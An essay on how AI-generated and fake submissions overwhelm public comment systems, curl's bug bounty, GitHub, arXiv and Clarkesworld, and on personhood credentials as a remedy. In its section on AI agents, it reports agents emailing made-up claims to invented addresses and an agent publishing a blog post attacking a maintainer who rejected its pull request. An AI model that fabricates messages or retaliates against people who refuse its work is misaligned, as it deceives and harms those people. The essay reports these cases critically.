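In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 8.5 million of the fake comments to a campaign funded by broadband companies and 7.7 million to one college student in California. Together they account for about 90% of the fakes.

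Neither needed a language model. The student, who supported net neutrality, used software that made up names and addresses. The broadband campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect people's details for advertisers, to recruit supporters of repeal, but several firms invented the support instead. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, three of the firms paid a total of $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited earnings, but the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had known about the fraud.

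In principle, false numbers shouldn't matter much, because a comment is not a vote. Steve Balla, who co-wrote a 2021 report on mass comments for a federal advisory agency, says in Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) that agencies mainly look for new information. A million copies of an argument contain no more information than one, so an agency can group them and read one. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) describes an agency that used software to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

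That method depends on people copying each other's wording. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), by Congress's audit office, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no policy on AI-written comments, which make duplicates harder for it to identify. An IRS proposal on digital assets drew more than 44,000 comments in 2023. At five minutes each, they would take one person nearly two years of full-time work to read. CFO Brew reports that the IRS is considering an AI tool to help, and that its lawyers are checking whether using one would satisfy the legal duty to review comments.

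The number of comments can still sway decision-makers. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 of the comments against it came from an AI-powered campaign platform, according to *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's executive director got an email thanking him for his "opposition".

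Staff then contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Planning Magazine reports that five replied and three denied having sent anything. Even if those five were typical, the true share of false names could be from about 15% to 95%. The agency did not establish that AI had written the comments, and nobody has shown that they changed the board's decision. The agency is now considering a check that each sender is human. By June 2026 other agencies were considering ways to screen out AI comments, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

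A bill in Congress would make such checks compulsory for federal agencies. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would require them to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment
- label mass comments, which it defines as an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people
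- adopt a public policy on mass and computer-generated comments within a year

Under the bill, an agency could publish one sample of a mass comment with a count of the rest. A House committee approved an amended version in July by 24 votes to 19, with every Republican vote in favour and every Democratic vote against, according to Legis1. The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January.

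The bill combines an identity check with the method that Usenet's volunteers used, down to the phrase "substantively identical". The identity check would stop a program like the student's if it worked. But Regulations.gov, the federal comment website, already uses a test meant to keep programs out, and AkiraBot's operator routinely got past such tests. The check also wouldn't affect a campaign group whose supporters each press a button to file a different AI-written letter, because a person submits each one. Grouping comments could also hide useful ones. If a nurse adds a paragraph about her asthma patients to a form letter, software may treat her letter as one more variation, and other people may never see it. The bill says that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, so officials would still have to look for additions like hers.

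### Bug reports and code

The free software tool curl transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team used to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. During 2025 they received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In July, Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine.

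The team tried several defences that resemble email's. The news site LWN describes the first three.

| What curl did | Closest measure against spam | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Asked reporters to declare AI use | "ADV" labels | Three or four did, then people stopped admitting it |
| Banned people who sent AI reports | Closing a spammer's account | They could open a new one the next day |
| Shamed them in public | Complaints and public lists of spammers | It helped, but not enough |
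| Stopped paying rewards, February 2026 | Cutting off the income | Reports fell at first, then reached record numbers |
| Refused all security reports for July 2026 | Blocking all mail | The team rested, and one report arrived by private email |
| Moved minor flaws to a public page, October 2026 | Usenet's public discussion of cancellations | Too early to judge |

Ending the rewards seemed at first to reduce the number of reports. In his weekly email of 12 February, Stenberg noted a fall but could not say why, because the project had also moved its reporting to a different website. It moved back on 1 March, still without rewards. By April the invented reports had practically disappeared, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities.

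Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain why the reports improved. Contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and curl's rewards didn't affect what people sent them. Better AI models are a likelier cause. Removing the money may have discouraged the worst reporters, but it did not reduce the work. For every 100 reports the team received in 2025, 5 of which described genuine vulnerabilities, it now received 200, of which about 31 did. Genuine vulnerabilities were easier to find among the reports, but the team had twice as many reports to read and about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

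The project received 18 reports on one day in May, which Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May compared with two months' worth two years earlier. He was already working 50-hour weeks before the surge, and in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) he wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. In July the team accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Nobody bought a contract to get around the restriction, which he took as a sign that companies using curl were not worried.

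The closure shut out everyone who had found a real flaw and was not a customer. It seems to have done no harm, but it risked delaying urgent reports. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) later announced that the project was bringing forward its October release because someone had reported a serious flaw, only the third since 2021 that the team had rated "high". If that report had come on 1 July, it would have waited a month.

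Requiring consent before reports are sent does not remove the burden of reading them either. In October curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed 5 and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it warned about. The team had asked for this bulk AI text, and 41 of the 45 reports were useful, yet Stenberg says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay so trivial.

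Software projects have had similar trouble. Outsiders propose changes to a project through pull requests, which a maintainer must review before merging. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers on the site, the largest for sharing code, merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. These figures count only accepted changes, so they show how much activity has grown but give little indication of how much junk is submitted. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* repeats one engineer's estimate that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests is legitimate.

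GitHub's main response is a rate limit, which lets a project cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. Pull requests opened by the person's AI agents count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Each cap applies to only one project, so someone allowed three open requests in each of 500 projects can have 1,500 open in total. GitHub says it is exploring controls across projects.

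The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto built Vouch, a reputation system in which newcomers can't contribute until a trusted person vouches for them, and maintainers can "denounce" bad contributors. Projects can share their lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains. Shared lists save work, but they bring back the problem companies had with blocklists, because a person whom one project denounces unfairly may lose access to many. Even without such mistakes, a capable student who knows nobody in the project has to find a sponsor before anyone looks at her code. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, which is why GitHub leaves them optional.

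### Papers and short stories

Scientists post papers on arXiv, a free website, often before other researchers have reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators check that a paper belongs there but do not review it fully. In *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles (surveys of other people's work) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write" (quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*). According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and called many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

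This rule excludes a kind of paper and relies on someone else's judgement of the author's work. Moderators don't have to detect AI text, and papers with new results can still appear at once. But journals and conferences must now do the reading, and they are flooded with submissions too. The rule also wrongly shuts out authors with a good survey or a timely policy argument, who may now wait months, and independent researchers who can't afford to attend a conference. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped accepting a university email address as enough proof of a new author's standing. Most newcomers now need an earlier paper on the site or an endorsement from an established author, which works much like Vouch.

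Fiction magazines met the problem earlier. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, has no submission fee and in 2023 paid 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story. People selling advice on making money with ChatGPT recommended such magazines. By 20 February 2023, Clarkesworld had received about 700 legitimate and 500 machine-written submissions that month, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. He reopened them in March, using software that flags suspicious stories. He keeps the software's workings secret for the same reason that mail companies do.

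The closure shut out every honest writer for those few weeks. Clarke had considered narrower measures and found that they would shut some writers out permanently. A submission fee would be hardest on people in poor countries, and blocking the regions that sent the most junk would also exclude the real authors who live there. Commercial identity checks cost more than most magazines could afford.

In 2026 the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper to support reviewing, but waived the fee if none of a paper's authors had submitted another. A student with one paper paid nothing, while a group with 30 owed up to $3,000. None of the institutions described here has adopted refundable deposits, but they would suit bug reports well because maintainers already decide whether each report was worth reading.

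### Messages from AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by operating software, including email, without a person approving each step. AI Village, a public experiment by a non-profit group, gives several agents computers and a shared goal. In 2025 its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up claims, and most never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses. On Christmas Day an agent whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent an unrequested thank-you letter to Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, who responded furiously. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

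That was an opt-in rule, and the organisers could apply it because they controlled the agents. A receiving company could hardly have noticed the mailing, because it came to about 150 messages a week, far below Google's threshold of 5,000 a day. It would, however, have exceeded a cap of 100 strangers a week.

An agent can also retaliate when its submission is rejected. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the charting software Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an agent because the project required a person to understand and answer for each change. The project had also reserved that task for newcomers to learn on. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. Danjou describes it as an agent that retaliates when refused, rather than a spam bot.

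Matplotlib's rule excludes unsupervised agents, so a useful change may go to waste. The change in this case was meant to speed up the software. Blocking the agent's account achieves little if its owner can start another, and for some time nobody knew who the owner was. GitHub's cap handles this problem better when GitHub can link the agent to a person, because every request the agent opens then counts toward the owner's limit. One retaliating agent and one experiment are too few to show how common such messages are.

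### Proving that a sender is a person

Many of these defences fail because one person can pretend to be many. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024, the personhood credential. It would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person, and that they have not already used it under another name, without revealing who they are. Suppose that Maria wants to comment on a regulation:

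1. She visits an issuer, such as a passport office, which checks that she is a real person and has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, s. The issuer signs it in a scrambled form, so it never sees s itself. The signed secret is her credential.
3. Her phone combines s with the name of the regulation, D, to produce a pseudonym, p = H(s, D). H is a hash function, like the one in Hashcash, so nobody can work backwards from p to s.
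4. The phone sends p with her comment, along with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation showing that p came from some secret the issuer had signed, without showing which one.
5. The agency checks the proof and searches its records for p. If it finds p, Maria has already commented, and it can refuse the second comment or replace the first.

When she comments on a different regulation, D changes and so does p. Neither agency can tell that the two comments came from the same person, even with the issuer's help.

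With one comment per credential, the Californian student could have filed one comment instead of 7.7 million. Someone banned by curl would return under the same pseudonym, and GitHub could apply a single cap across all its projects. The South Coast agency would have known how many people were behind the 20,000 emails it received. But a credential doesn't show who wrote a text or whether its sender read it. Stenberg's team would still have received 18 reports in a day if 18 people had sent them, and Maria could give her credential to an agent.

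She could also rent out her credential. The broadband campaign in 2017 cost about $4.2 million, or roughly 50 cents per comment. At $1 per loan, 8.5 million comments would cost $8.5 million and require 8.5 million lenders, which would be very hard to arrange in secret. But 20,000 comments to a regional agency would cost $20,000, and an industry with a lot at stake might easily pay that. Some trade of this kind already exists. World, a company that issues credentials to people who let it scan their irises, found in 2023 that people were selling verified accounts, reportedly for about $30. The privacy protection makes renting harder to catch, because nobody can see that one credential has been used to comment on 50 unrelated regulations. A phone can require a scan of its owner's face before each use, but a paid lender can simply complete the scan.

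The mathematics does not fully protect Maria's privacy. The issuer knows that she enrolled and may hold her biometric data. Kenya suspended World's scanning in 2023, and Spain did in 2024, over concerns about personal data. Maria's internet address or writing style may still identify her. If she loses her phone, the issuer must cancel the old credential before giving her a new one, or she will have two. If many websites come to require a credential, its issuer can keep a person off all of them.

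A credential requirement would be most likely to shut out people without identity documents or a suitable phone, and people with reason to fear an official register, such as an undocumented worker who wants to describe conditions in a factory. An agency could avoid this by using credentials only to count supporters and opponents, and reading unverified comments for the facts in them. It would then read the worker's account without counting 20,000 unverified emails as 20,000 people.

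### Abuse or assistance?

People who defend AI-assisted submissions point out that the old barriers kept out worthwhile submissions as well as junk. The White House's 2024 report noted that generative AI might help someone new to the process draft a comment, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* argues that it could help people structure their views in ways more likely to influence an agency. Trade associations have always been able to pay lawyers to do that. The same help matters to a programmer who writes poor English, or to someone whose disability makes typing slow. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports when curl's bounty ended. He now rejects advice to "ignore the slop", because leaving a real flaw unrepaired endangers users no matter how someone found it.

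Critics reply that AI help benefits the writer but makes more work for the reader. As GitHub puts it, "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Stenberg himself complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves, and wishes that reporters would at least write the first paragraph. Officials could recognize old-fashioned form letters, but an official who reads 5,000 differently worded letters may believe that 5,000 people each wrote their own.

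Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on what the institution wants from a submission. The curl team wants to know about flaws, so a report is useful if it is right, and the team can sensibly ask the sender to test it first. Hashimoto's project Ghostty takes this approach. *The driver not the car*, by 1984commitlog, reports that the project allows AI if contributors disclose it and test the result, on the grounds that "It's the people, not the tools". A planning office that wants to know how residents feel needs evidence that each resident agreed to the letter, but has little reason to care who wrote it. Clarkesworld wants stories that people wrote, so it can fairly refuse a good one from a machine, though no detector is reliable enough to enforce that without sometimes accusing an honest author.
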